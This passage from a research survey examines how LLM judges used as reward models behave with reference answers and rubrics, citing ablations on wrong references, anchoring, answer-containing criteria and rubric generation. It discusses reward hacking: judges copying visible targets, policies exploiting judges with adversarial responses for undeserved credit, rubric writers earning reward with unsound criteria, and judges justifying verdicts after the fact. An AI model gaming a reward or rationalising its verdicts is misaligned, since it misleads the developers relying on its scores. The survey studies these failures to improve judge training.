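The judges that had seen references in training did worse at every size, and by much more than 0.18 points, but the columns differ in more than references. Swapping the answers is an unlikely cause of the loss, since it raised agreement by 0.64 points when Zhu and colleagues tested it alone on 3,500 examples. A more likely cause is that the mixed training left fewer examples without references. Consistency, however, was 0.95 to 3.43 points higher for the judges trained with all the methods. These figures weaken any claim that the 0.18-point result holds in general, and they are a reason to repeat the crossed test with more data.

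### Traces written with the verdict in view

A hint names the best response but contains no solution, so a model can repeat that choice and write a critique to justify it. Some of the hinted traces that Liu and colleagues prepared for DeepSeek-GRM contain such shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

For each case, they generated three traces without a hint and one with a hint, and discarded any trace that gave the wrong verdict. They also dropped cases the model got right in all three unhinted attempts.

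Their ablation removed each kind of trace from the first, supervised stage of training. The overall score averages four sets of tests.

| Traces in the supervised stage | Overall | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted and unhinted | 68.8 | 59.6 |
| Unhinted only | 68.0 | 58.2 |
| Hinted only | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| Neither | 66.1 | 57.8 |

Removing the unhinted traces lowered the overall score more than removing the hinted ones, and Liu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may be the reason. The scores on PPE Correctness don't fit this explanation well. That benchmark depends heavily on reasoning, so shortcuts should lower scores most there, yet hinted traces alone gave a slightly higher score than unhinted traces alone. The differences are small, and the two sets differed in size and in the cases they covered. The ablation does show that traces written with the verdict in view were useful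 overall, even though some contained poor reasoning.

Liu and colleagues saw the shortcuts as a reason to add reinforcement learning. In that stage, the judge no longer has a hint, so it cannot earn the reward by repeating one. Reinforcement learning alone raised the overall score from 66.1 to 68.7, about as much as the traces alone had, and using both raised it to 69.9. But this remedy works only because the hint is gone. If a reference stayed in the prompt during reinforcement learning, the judge would still earn rewards by comparing responses with it.

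### Reinforcement learning has had only partial tests

No published study appears to have used reinforcement learning to train judges both with and without references and then tested each judge under both conditions. DeepSeek-GRM covers half of this design by training a judge without references and testing it with and without them. Its result rose from 59.8% without references to 91.6% with them, whereas JudgeLM's judge, also trained without references, handled them badly.

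Several differences between the two judges could explain this. DeepSeek-GRM is almost four times as large, and its training included more than a million general instruction examples, which may have preserved its ability to follow new kinds of prompt. PPE Correctness also has checkable answers, and its labels stay the same whether or not the judge sees a reference. Format bias may be largely a weakness of small judges with narrow training. If so, developers who want a judge to use references may not need to include them in training, at least for questions with one right answer.

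In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges of machine translation on about 60,000 pairs of translations that professional translators had scored. The prompt contained the source text, two translations and a reference translation, with a warning that the reference was "not always perfect". The judge wrote an analysis and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. The reward was zero if the judge ranked the pair wrongly. Otherwise, the reward was larger the closer the scores were to the human ones.

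Unlike the reward in the illustration, this one can differ between correct verdicts, because a judge that ranks every pair correctly can still earn a higher reward by improving its scores. Judging a translation also requires less outside knowledge than judging an answer to a science question, because the source text contains the meaning the translation should convey.

Tan and colleagues then gave the judges deliberately faulty translations, with and without a reference. The table shows the average scores, which should all be low.

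| Fault | 7B, with / without | 14B, with / without | 32B, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 1.00 / 0.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Copy of the source text | 76.92 / 90.38 | 11.35 / 28.07 | 2.76 / 1.30 |
| Wrong language | 43.69 / 33.15 | 14.6 / 12.1 | 8.30 / 8.0 |
| Unrelated text | 1.5 / 2.0 | 0.6 / 1.0 | 1.3 / 3.5 |

Removing the reference hurt the judges only in some cases, most clearly on copies of the source text, which the 7B and 14B judges scored 13 to 17 points higher without a reference. These judges may have learned to look for agreement between texts, and a copy agrees perfectly with the source. But the 7B judge scored copies highly even with a reference, and the 32B judge did slightly better without one. All three sizes also correctly gave translations into the wrong language lower scores when they had no reference.

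These are crude faults, and a judge can recognise an empty translation without any skill in assessing ordinary ones. Tan and colleagues' experiment with revising translations is more relevant to reasoning. They had Qwen2.5 models revise their own translations, either unaided or with the judge's analysis. Presumably the judge wrote these analyses without references, since a system that already had a good translation would have little need to revise another. Measured by an automatic metric, the analysis helped at every size:

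| Size of translator and judge | First translation | Revised unaided | Revised with the judge's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 63.4 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| 14B | 68.2 | 70.4 | 71.6 |
| 32B | 70.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |

If the analyses were produced without references, a judge trained with references could still produce useful analyses of translations without them. But the gains over unaided revision are only 0.7 to 1.2 points, and the comparison does not include the judge's starting model or a version trained without references, either of which might have produced equally good analyses.

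*SSR-Zero* (2025) trained a translation model on rewards from its own assessments of its translations, with and without a reference in the assessment prompt. Adding the reference raised the model's score for translating Chinese into English from 87.37 to 87.73 and lowered its score for English into Chinese from 86.39 to 85.25. These scores measure translation quality, so they don't show whether training with references made the model better or worse at judging without them.

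The missing experiment could adapt an existing training setup. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model judges solutions to problems with known answers. The model sees only the problem and a solution, and its verdict must match a label determined by the reference. A second model could be trained on the same problems, solutions and labels, but with the reference added to the prompt. Testing both models with and without references would then show how much including the reference in the training prompt changes a judge's ability to judge without one.

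## What judges do with a wrong, partial or non-unique reference

A reference answer can be wrong, cover only part of what a good answer contains, or be one of many good answers. A judge can then fail by ignoring the reference when it is supposed to grade by it, or by relying on the reference when it should have checked the response.

Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models prompted to judge without being trained for it. The exceptions are Prometheus-2 (a later version of Prometheus) and a group of decision models built to answer fixed-choice questions about a text.

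### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

Lee and colleagues ran their wrong-reference test on 13 prompted judges, using about 3,450 questions from four public datasets. They made two kinds of wrong reference. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so the reference answer for the number of University of California campuses became 126 instead of 10. For plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote believable wrong answers, and the researchers kept only those that none of the 13 judges accepted as true.

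The table shows results, in per cent, for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. A verdict counts as right if it follows the reference in the prompt. The last two columns split the accuracy under wrong references by which answer the judge was grading.

| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference | Accepts the answer that matches it | Rejects the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
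| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

A judge that only compared the answer with the reference would score 100 in both of the last two columns, and one that graded only from its own knowledge would score close to 0 in both. Most of these judges do neither. GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen3-4B reject almost everything, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and their own knowledge. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B accepts almost everything, as if agreement with either were enough. The two Qwen versions make opposite mistakes, which their similar overall accuracy doesn't show.

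On SciQ, the 13 judges lost between 2.3 and 59.8 points with random swaps, and between 1.3 and 22.0 with plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not solve the problem. Their comparisons within model families support this, since Qwen-2.5-32B lost more than the 7B version on one dataset. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, so the problem may be much smaller in recent frontier models.

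Judges seem to lose accuracy with a wrong reference because it conflicts with their own answers. When Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference, the loss nearly disappeared. The loss was larger when the wrong reference named a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, for which a judge is less likely to have a firm answer.

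### Telling the judge to obey

Lee and colleagues tried four prompt changes to reduce the accuracy GPT-4o lost when the reference was wrong. The table shows how many points it still lost. NQ-Open is a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to rely only on the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
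| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The direct instruction reduced the loss in every column, but most of it remained. On both of these datasets, reasoning improved results for plausible swaps and worsened them for random swaps. The researchers read 50 traces in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge overruled the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was Bing Russell. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan instead, and rejected the answer "Bing Russell".

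Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on cases where the reference contradicts what the model believes, but they did not try it.

### Should a judge follow a wrong reference?

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should follow the reference even when it conflicts with the judge's training data, because the judge is told to grade by the reference and the reference may be more recent than that data. Some datasets also contain deliberately false answers, to test whether a model can work from the text it is given. On this view, the judge that rejected "Bing Russell" should have accepted it.

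The argument is weaker for a reward judge because its verdicts train a policy. A policy rewarded for answering "Bing Russell" learns something false, which is what critics of comparison fear. However, a judge that ignores the reference does not necessarily reward the truth either. On SciQ, GPT-4o rejected the true answer 85.5% of the time when the reference was wrong, so a policy would rarely have been rewarded for being right.

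Whether a judge should defer depends on which is wrong more often, the reference or the judge. Let $e$ be the share of references that are wrong and $j$ the share of questions the judge would answer wrongly, and suppose that these errors are independent. When the two disagree, the reference alone is right with probability proportional to $(1-e)j$, and the judge alone with probability proportional to $e(1-j)$. The reference is the better guide whenever

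$$(1-e)\,j > e\,(1-j), \quad \text{that is, whenever } e < j$$

If 5% of references are wrong and the judge would get 30% of the questions wrong on its own, the reference is right in about 85% of their disagreements. If the judge would get only 2% wrong, the judge is right in about 71% of disagreements. Both situations occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found many mistakes in GPT-4 references, and a capable judge should often overrule references like those.

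A third option is for the judge to report that the reference looks wrong, so that developers can drop the case from the policy's training. None of the prompts in the table above includes this option.

### Excusing a flaw because the reference is in view

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and rely too much on the reference. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of tool use. Five models planned sequences of tool calls for 3,808 business requests, each written in an easy, a medium and a hard version. Six prompted judges then scored the plans on tool choice, arguments, call order and how much of the request they covered, both with and without a reference sequence in the prompt. A program scored the same plans by comparing them with the reference, and "alignment" measures how close a judge's scores came to the program's.

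Giving the judge the reference raised its alignment for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The declines are unexpected because a judge with the reference has the same material as the program. Averaged over the five planning models, Gemini's alignment fell by 5.6 points on the easy requests and by only 0.7 on the hard ones.

In one case, a user had spent $4,800 on cloud services in 15 days and asked whether an $8,000 budget would last another ten days. The plan called a tool that needed a predicted trend as input, but no earlier step had produced one. Gemini marked the plan down for the missing input when it judged without the reference, but with the reference it gave full marks for order, with the explanation that the two tools were independent and could run in any order.

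Verma and colleagues counted 1,322 such cases in Gemini's scores for hard requests. In each, Gemini scored higher than the program when it was given the reference, and about the same or lower when it was not. They give no rate, but the count would be about 7% of the benchmark's 18,024 usable hard plans, or a larger share if it covers only some of the planning models. They did not look for similar cases in GPT-5.4's scores, so its smaller decline may have another cause.

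Excusing flaws may not be the main reason for Gemini's decline, either. The fall was concentrated in the scores for order, where alignment dropped from 80.4% to 64.2%. Verma and colleagues say judges penalised harmless differences from the reference sequence, which is excessive strictness rather than the leniency seen in the cloud-budget case. A human check also suggests strictness. On 120 hard plans, Gemini with the reference was 10.2 points further from one annotator's verdicts than from the program's, and the annotator was more lenient than the program.

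### A reference from the wrong task

Verma and colleagues also replaced the reference with one from a different request. The table shows alignment in per cent for plans written by Llama-3.3-70B.

| Judge and difficulty | No reference | Right reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, easy | 95.7 | 90.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, hard | 84.6 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| QwQ-32B, easy | 95.6 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
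| QwQ-32B, hard | 84.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

Having a reference in the prompt seems to have changed how Gemini graded, regardless of what the reference contained. Gemini's alignment suggests that this was not anchoring, which is the paper's conclusion. If Gemini had compared these plans with a reference for another request, it would have marked nearly all of them as failures, because the tools would not match. Most of the plans were good, so its alignment would have fallen sharply. It stayed at 78.9% or higher, so Gemini cannot have been matching plans to the wrong reference.

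The control's baseline also doesn't match the main results. For the same judges and planning model, the main results show 82.2% for Gemini and 87.5% for QwQ on hard requests with the right reference, several points higher than in this table. By those figures, QwQ benefited from a right reference and lost that benefit when the reference was wrong, as a judge that both compares and checks should.

Prometheus-2, the only judge in the study trained to judge, did worse with a reference than without one in all 15 combinations of planning model and difficulty, by 1.6 to 3.8 points. This is weak evidence about training with references, because Prometheus-2 judged tool calls poorly with or without one. Its alignment ranged from 57% to 69%, and it agreed with the other judges barely more often than chance.

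Verma and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these judges' scores. They expect that an agent trained with a judge that anchors to references would learn to imitate the reference's surface form and would be penalized too little for missing steps.

### References and responses that cover only part of the answer

When a response and a reference contain different information, the verdict depends on whether the judge checks the response against the reference or the reference against the response. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* with prompted judges that labelled each response as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference.

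The ASQA dataset contains ambiguous questions with several right answers. Zhang built each partial response from the first half of a question's answers, so everything in it could be true even though half the answers were missing. In one prompt, Zhang told the judges to split the response into claims and look for each in the reference. In another, Zhang told them to split the reference into claims and look for each in the response. In a third, Zhang gave them a general rubric that mentioned completeness. The table shows the percentage of partial responses that the judges recognised as partial.

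| Judge | Splits the response | General rubric | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 |

A judge that checks only what the response contains has no list of what the response leaves out. Splitting the reference supplies that list, but also makes everything in the reference a requirement. When Zhang had a model write full answers to the ASQA questions, the prompt that splits the reference marked most of them as incomplete. Nobody had verified that the answers were complete, so some of those verdicts may have been right. On 60 cases that Zhang labelled by hand, using a looser standard of completeness, splitting the response worked better than the general rubric for every judge.

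If the reference is incomplete, the two directions of checking should produce different errors. A judge that looks for each claim of the response in the reference will find no support for a true claim that the reference omits, and will penalise it. A judge that looks for each claim of the reference in the response will ignore any claim the response adds, whether it is true or false.

### One right answer or many

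Even a correct and complete reference can mislead a judge if other good answers look different. Verma and colleagues describe a plan for checking whether a $184.73 purchase was unusual. The reference examined the time of the purchase, then the amount, then combined the results. The plan examined the amount first. The order of these two checks makes no difference, but the program gave the plan only 0.33 for order because just one call was in the same position as in the reference. QwQ-32B gave the plan full marks both with and without the reference.

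News summaries allow far more variation than this, since two good summaries may report different facts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, prompted judges that saw only the summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.565, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a correct reference summary did not help (0.552). When the judges also had the original article, adding the reference removed 82% of the gain in precision from the article. A judge that relies on the reference may flag a true sentence as an error because the reference omits it. The same paper found that a reference did help on questions with a single answer.

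*To Jev or Not to Jev* found a similar contrast with its 14 decision models. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference per task, and the decision model judged whether each response's final answer agreed with it. This check suits JudgeBench better than RewardBench 2, where a response may have no final answer. The table shows percentage accuracy for the four strongest models and two weaker ones.

| Model | JudgeBench, no reference | JudgeBench, reference | RewardBench 2, no reference | RewardBench 2, reference |
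|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 83.7 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 81.8 |
| d1-ultra | 84.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3 | 91.4 | 81.7 | 75.4 |
| DReX v2.0 | 77.4 | 90.9 | 65.3 | 77.4 |
| Kev-4B | 66.6 | 88.0 | 57.3 | 68.5 |

All 14 models improved on JudgeBench. On RewardBench 2, the four strongest got worse while the other ten improved, two of them by less than half a point. Even a poorly suited reference can help a weak judge, because the judge has little knowledge for the reference to displace.

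Part of the decline may come from the change in format. The models chose directly among the responses without a reference, but assessed each response separately with a reference. When d1-ultra assessed responses separately using a checklist and no reference, its accuracy also fell, to 81.0%. Jev's rose to 83.0% in the same setup, so the format is less likely to explain its drop to 75.4%.

On single-answer tasks, a reference can replace a lot of reasoning. Kev-4B, which answers without reasoning, scored 88.0% on JudgeBench with a reference. A generative model of the same size scored 84.0% by reasoning without a reference. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but the generative model took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

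### Which tasks suit a reference in the training prompt

A reference suits a task when disagreeing with it is good evidence that a response is wrong. The table applies this test to the kinds of task above. The last column is inferred from judges that mostly weren't trained with references, so it needs testing on judges that were.

| Task | How a good response can differ from the reference | What to include in the training prompt |
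|---|---|---|
| Calculation or settled fact | In wording only | The reference |
| Fact that changes over time | In the answer itself, at a different date | The reference and its date |
| Question with several answers | By adding answers the reference omits | A complete list, or a warning that the list is partial |
| Sequence of tool calls | In the order of independent steps, or by using equivalent tools | The reference and a note of which steps depend on others |
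| Summary | In which facts it reports | The source text |
| Story or personal advice | In almost everything | No reference |

These recommendations are for judges that will also have reference answers or rubrics when they are used. If a judge will later work without references, the first row becomes the riskiest, because it gives the judge the strongest incentive to compare responses with the reference instead of solving the problem.

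### How many wrong references to include

Deliberately wrong references can be used to test whether a judge blindly matches its reference, or to train the judge. In a test, the number of wrong references matters more than their share of the prompts. If a judge follows about half of them, a test with 50 wrong references estimates that rate to within about 14 percentage points, and one with 400 to within about 5. The simplest design gives the judge every case twice, once with the right reference and once with a wrong one.

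Such a test needs both correct responses and responses that match the wrong reference. Otherwise, a judge that rejects everything, as GPT-4o nearly did on SciQ, could appear to be checking the reference. The wrong references should also be plausible, because a judge can dismiss an implausible one, such as "Bing Russell", without solving the problem.

In training, wrong references reduce the reward for comparing. Suppose that comparing gives the right verdict with probability $c$ when the reference is right, and that solving does so with probability $s$ either way. If the wrong references always point to the wrong verdict, a judge that compares is right with probability $1-c$ in those cases. With a share $w$ of wrong references, comparing and solving earn the same average reward when

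$$c(1-w) + (1-c)\,w = s, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \frac{c-s}{2c-1}$$

With the earlier illustrative values of 95% for comparing and 60% for solving, $w$ is 39%. If the judge can solve 90% of the problems, $w$ falls to just under 6%. A few wrong references can remove a strong judge's incentive. For a weak judge, so many references would have to be wrong that leaving them out of the prompt would be simpler.

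A smaller share of wrong references could still teach a judge to follow the reference by default and overrule it when it finds a mistake, but only if the judge still checks the reference in some traces. Suppose the judge solves the problem itself in one trace in ten, with 60% accuracy, and follows the wrong reference in the rest. About 39% of groups of eight traces then contain at least one correct verdict that training can reinforce. If the judge solves the problem in only one trace in a hundred, about 5% of groups do. Developers should therefore include wrong references from the start, before the judge gets used to only comparing answers with the reference.

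Training on these cases rewards the judge for checking the reference if the labels are based on what is actually correct, but for setting its own knowledge aside if they are based on the reference, as in the fine-tuning that Lee and colleagues suggest.

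## Whether rubrics and checklists have the same effect as reference answers

A reference answer shows the judge one good response, while a rubric lists what the judge should check for. Different essays can satisfy the same rubric, so a rubric avoids the problem of good answers that don't look like the reference. It should also give the judge less to copy during training. How far this holds depends on the wording of each criterion.

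### When a criterion contains the answer

Here are four criteria for Tim's problem, applied to the response that prices the bundle at $8 and answers 42:

| Criterion | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|
| "Says the saving is $34" | Find the final answer and compare it with 34 |
| "Prices the bundle at $16" | Find the price of the bundle and compare it with 16 |
| "Applies the discount to both services" | Work out whether $8 covers one service or two |
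| "Calculates the saving correctly" | Solve the problem |

The criteria that contain a number are small reference answers. A judge can mark them without understanding the problem, and if the number is wrong, the judge will make the same mistake as with a wrong reference answer. "Says the saving is $42" would let the bad response pass. The discount criterion contains no value to match. It directs the judge to the step where the response goes wrong, but the judge still has to follow the arithmetic.

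In training, a rubric full of values therefore gives the judge nearly the same incentive to compare as a reference answer does. With the discount criterion, the judge gains little by matching text, but outcome-only training would still let it ignore the rubric.

### Training a judge to apply a supplied rubric

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hide the answers from the judge when the criteria contain them. Their policy answers questions about images, and each question has a rubric of about three criteria, written by frontier models. About 61% of the criteria have a definite value, such as a number, a time or a position in the image. For these, the judge only extracts the value that the response gives, and a program compares it with the target. On Tim's problem, the judge would report the response's answer, 42, without seeing the target,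 34.

The remaining criteria, such as whether an explanation has the same meaning as a reference text, need judgment. For these criteria, the judge sees the reference text and gives credit of 0, 0.5 or 1. It never sees the image, because it might then answer the question itself and credit the response with an answer the response doesn't contain.

To label the judge's training data, Yu and colleagues had several frontier models apply each rubric to sampled responses and took the median credit. The judge receives one reward for correctly formatted output and another for content. The content reward is the fraction of criteria the judge handles correctly. An extracted value has to pass the program's check, and a credit has to match the label.

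The table shows accuracy in per cent on 1,000 held-out responses.

| Version of the judge | Extracted values | Credits | Criteria fully correct | Responses with every criterion correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.5 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.1 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96.3 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 87.3 |

Some of the early improvement came from learning the procedure, since the untrained judge chose the right kind of check for only 82% of criteria. Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning mainly on credits, the part that requires judgment, and only by 1.7 points. Accuracy here means agreement with the frontier models, which can be wrong.

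Yu and colleagues got their more important result by showing the judge what they normally hide from it. They constructed 1,000 bad responses and measured how often the judge gave undeserved credit. Some work through the problem without settling on an answer, some reach a plausible wrong answer, and some are deliberate attempts to fool the judge.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Undeserved credit: plausible but wrong | Undeserved credit: adversarial |
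|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets and image hidden | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| "Unlimited exposure", including targets | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that a judge that can see the target copies it, or anchors on it, instead of extracting what the response says. On adversarial responses, undeserved credit rose from 21.4% to 27.6% for extracted values and from 13.7% to 15.5% for credits. The larger increase for values is what one would expect if copying is the cause. If unlimited exposure also includes the image, the targets account for only part of the increase. Either way, ordinary accuracy hardly changes, so a standard test would miss the problem, but a policy in training would exploit it by continuing to produce whatever earns undeserved credit.

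A rubric can also reward more than a reference answer does. Yu and colleagues trained policies on three datasets, using either the full rubric or only a check of the final answer. The rubric raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points. They reported each run's best checkpoint on those same benchmarks, so both sets of scores are probably a little high.

### Rubrics derived from preferences

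A model can write a rubric when nobody supplies one. OpenRubrics derives its rubrics by comparing a preferred response with a rejected one, a method that Shan and Shao classify as contrastive rubric generation. For Tim's problem, comparing a response that answers 34 with one that answers 42 might produce the criterion about discounting both services. The comparison shows which differences mattered, but it also lets the preference label influence the rubric.

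Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, build on this data. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two 8B models: a writer that sees only the user's request and produces a rubric, and a judge that uses the rubric to choose between two responses. Both begin by imitating existing rubrics and judgments. Reinforcement learning then alternates between them:

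1. The writer stays fixed and produces one rubric per case. The judge trains on these rubrics, earning a reward for the right verdict and another for addressing every criterion in the required format.
2. The judge stays fixed. The writer produces new rubrics and earns a reward of 1 whenever the judge reaches the right verdict with its rubric.

In one example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent and mentions caring about both physical and psychological violence. The rubric for this question requires a response to address thumb wars directly and to consider both kinds of violence. One response discusses armed conflict instead, so it fails. The rubric doesn't state whether a thumb war is violent, so the judge has to read the responses to apply it.

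The table gives the average over ten sets of preference tests, in per cent. Rubric-RM is the OpenRubrics system, which learns by imitation alone.

| System | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write a rubric and judge | 58.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 |
| Rubric-ARM, training the writer before the judge | 72.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, without the format reward | 72.6 |

Xu and colleagues argue that the order matters because a stronger judge gives the writer a less noisy reward. But in both ablations, more than 70% of the loss comes from one test of precise instruction-following, where the full system scored 41.9% and the altered versions scored about 25%. On several other tests, the altered versions did slightly better.

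Neither ablation trains the same model to judge without a rubric, so the results don't isolate what the rubric contributes. Rubric-ARM beat RM-R1's 7B judges by 13 points or more, but those judges started from different models. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM averaged 55.4 on instruction-following and preference benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for the one trained with RM-R1.

The writer's reward is also flawed, because it depends only on whether the rubric leads the judge to the right verdict, and an unsound rubric can do that. For example, if the preferred responses in the data tend to be longer, a criterion that demands thorough detail will earn rewards. On a problem with a checkable answer, the writer could also work out the answer and include it as a criterion, which would carry the same risk as a solution that the judge writes for itself.

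### One rubric for every response

DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles after reading the responses, so it can choose relevant criteria, but it can also choose criteria that favor the response it would have scored higher anyway. If a pointwise judge writes a new rubric for each response, one response may score higher just because its rubric was easier.

In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested the alternative of writing the criteria from the request alone and applying them to every response. They prompted Qwen3-Max, without further training, to score responses in three ways. The table shows percentage accuracy, with the number of responses per request in brackets.

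| Method | RewardBench (2) | RewardBench 2 (4) | RM-Bench (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| New criteria for each response | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| The same criteria for all responses | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

The advantage of shared criteria over separate ones grows from 0.3 to 1.5 points as the number of responses rises, which fits the explanation. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so the trend is only suggestive.

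Hu and colleagues then trained a 4B judge, CE-RM-4B, to work this way. For each request, the judge writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to score the preferred and rejected responses twice each. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher. Suppose that with one set, the preferred response scores 8 and 6 and the rejected response scores 7 and 5. The preferred response scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the reward for the criteria is 0.75. The evaluation that gave it 8 gets a reward of 1 because 8 is higher than both of the rejected response's scores, and the evaluation that gave it 6 gets 0.5 because 6 is higher than only one of them.

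To test the effect on a policy, they trained Qwen3-8B with this judge and with a version that wrote new criteria for each response. With groups of eight responses, the policy scored 77.6 on Arena-Hard with shared criteria and 72.1 without, and 49.1 and 39.9 on creative writing. These gaps are much larger than those on the judging benchmarks. GRPO compares several responses to the same request, so inconsistent criteria do more harm in training than on the benchmarks.

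### Does a better rubric produce a better verdict?

Liu and colleagues ran a small test of rubric quality before training DeepSeek-GRM. They had GPT-4o write principles and score the responses four times per case, and kept the principles that led to scores matching the known label. They then tested GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B as judges with no principles, with principles the judge wrote itself, and with the filtered principles. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

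| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that suitable principles lead to better judgments, but the filter that selects the principles uses the label. Suppose one set of principles stresses brevity and favours response A, while another stresses detail and favours response B. The filter keeps whichever set picks the labelled winner, even if neither is better as a general standard. A filtered principle can therefore carry information about the verdict, and such a filter cannot be applied to unlabelled cases.

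Even with this advantage, GPT-4o gained less than two points on either test. One possible reason is that a strong judge already applies sensible criteria without writing them down. Another is that the filter leaves no principles for the hardest cases, which GPT-4o misjudges all four times. Gemma gained much more on Chat Hard, where the filtered principles also gave it a stronger model's ideas about what to check.

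Principles seem more useful to a judge trained to write them. Removing principle generation lowered DeepSeek-GRM's overall score from 69.9% to 67.5%. Some of that drop could be because the judge had less text in which to reason before scoring.

Hu and colleagues come closest to testing a trained judge with its rubric replaced. They kept CE-RM-4B as the judge but gave it criteria from an earlier version of itself, which had only imitated Qwen3-Max. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench:

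| Who writes the criteria | Who judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 76.5 |
| Earlier version | CE-RM-4B | 80.0 |
| CE-RM-4B | CE-RM-4B | 81.1 |

Of the 4.6 points gained, 3.5 came from better judging with the old criteria and 1.1 from better criteria. This is evidence that the judge learned more than how to follow a good rubric. The swap was a mild test, though, because the earlier version had already learned from a strong model's criteria. Using a rubric written for an unrelated request would be a much stronger test of how far the verdict depends on the rubric.

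The same experiment does show that CE-RM-4B's scores depend on its rubric. When it scored a response repeatedly, the variance of the scores was 0.181 with the same criteria and 0.441 when it wrote new criteria each time. If the criteria had no effect on the scores, the variance would have been about the same in both cases.

The variety of rubrics used in training may also matter. Four sets of criteria with two evaluations per response gave an average of 77.4% over five benchmarks, while three sets with three evaluations gave 75.3%, despite using slightly more outputs in total. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that improving the criteria matters more. It could also mean that the judge benefits from practising with more rubrics.

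These effects are all smaller than most of those found for reference answers on checkable questions. Prometheus's performance on familiar rubrics also fell far less when its developers removed the rubric than when they removed the reference. A rubric without answers narrows the judge's task, but the judge must still work out what is correct, so a weak judge can still make many mistakes.

### When the reasons follow the verdict

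A judge given a sensible rubric can still choose a verdict first and justify it afterwards, as STEP-GRM's developers suspected their outcome-only judge did. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that judges often chose the right response while giving flawed critiques. By contrast, models solving mathematics problems very rarely reached the right answer with invalid reasoning, since an invalid argument seldom leads to the right number.

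*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Gemini-3-Pro compared each judge's trace with a reference explanation and checked whether the trace identified the factors that decided the case. In one illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the judge correctly picks the more sympathetic response, but does so because of its bullet points.

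They also compared outcome-only training with their own method, R-Align, which rewards a right verdict only if another model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds that the judge's reasons match the reference explanation. The table shows the percentage of right verdicts that had the wrong reasons.

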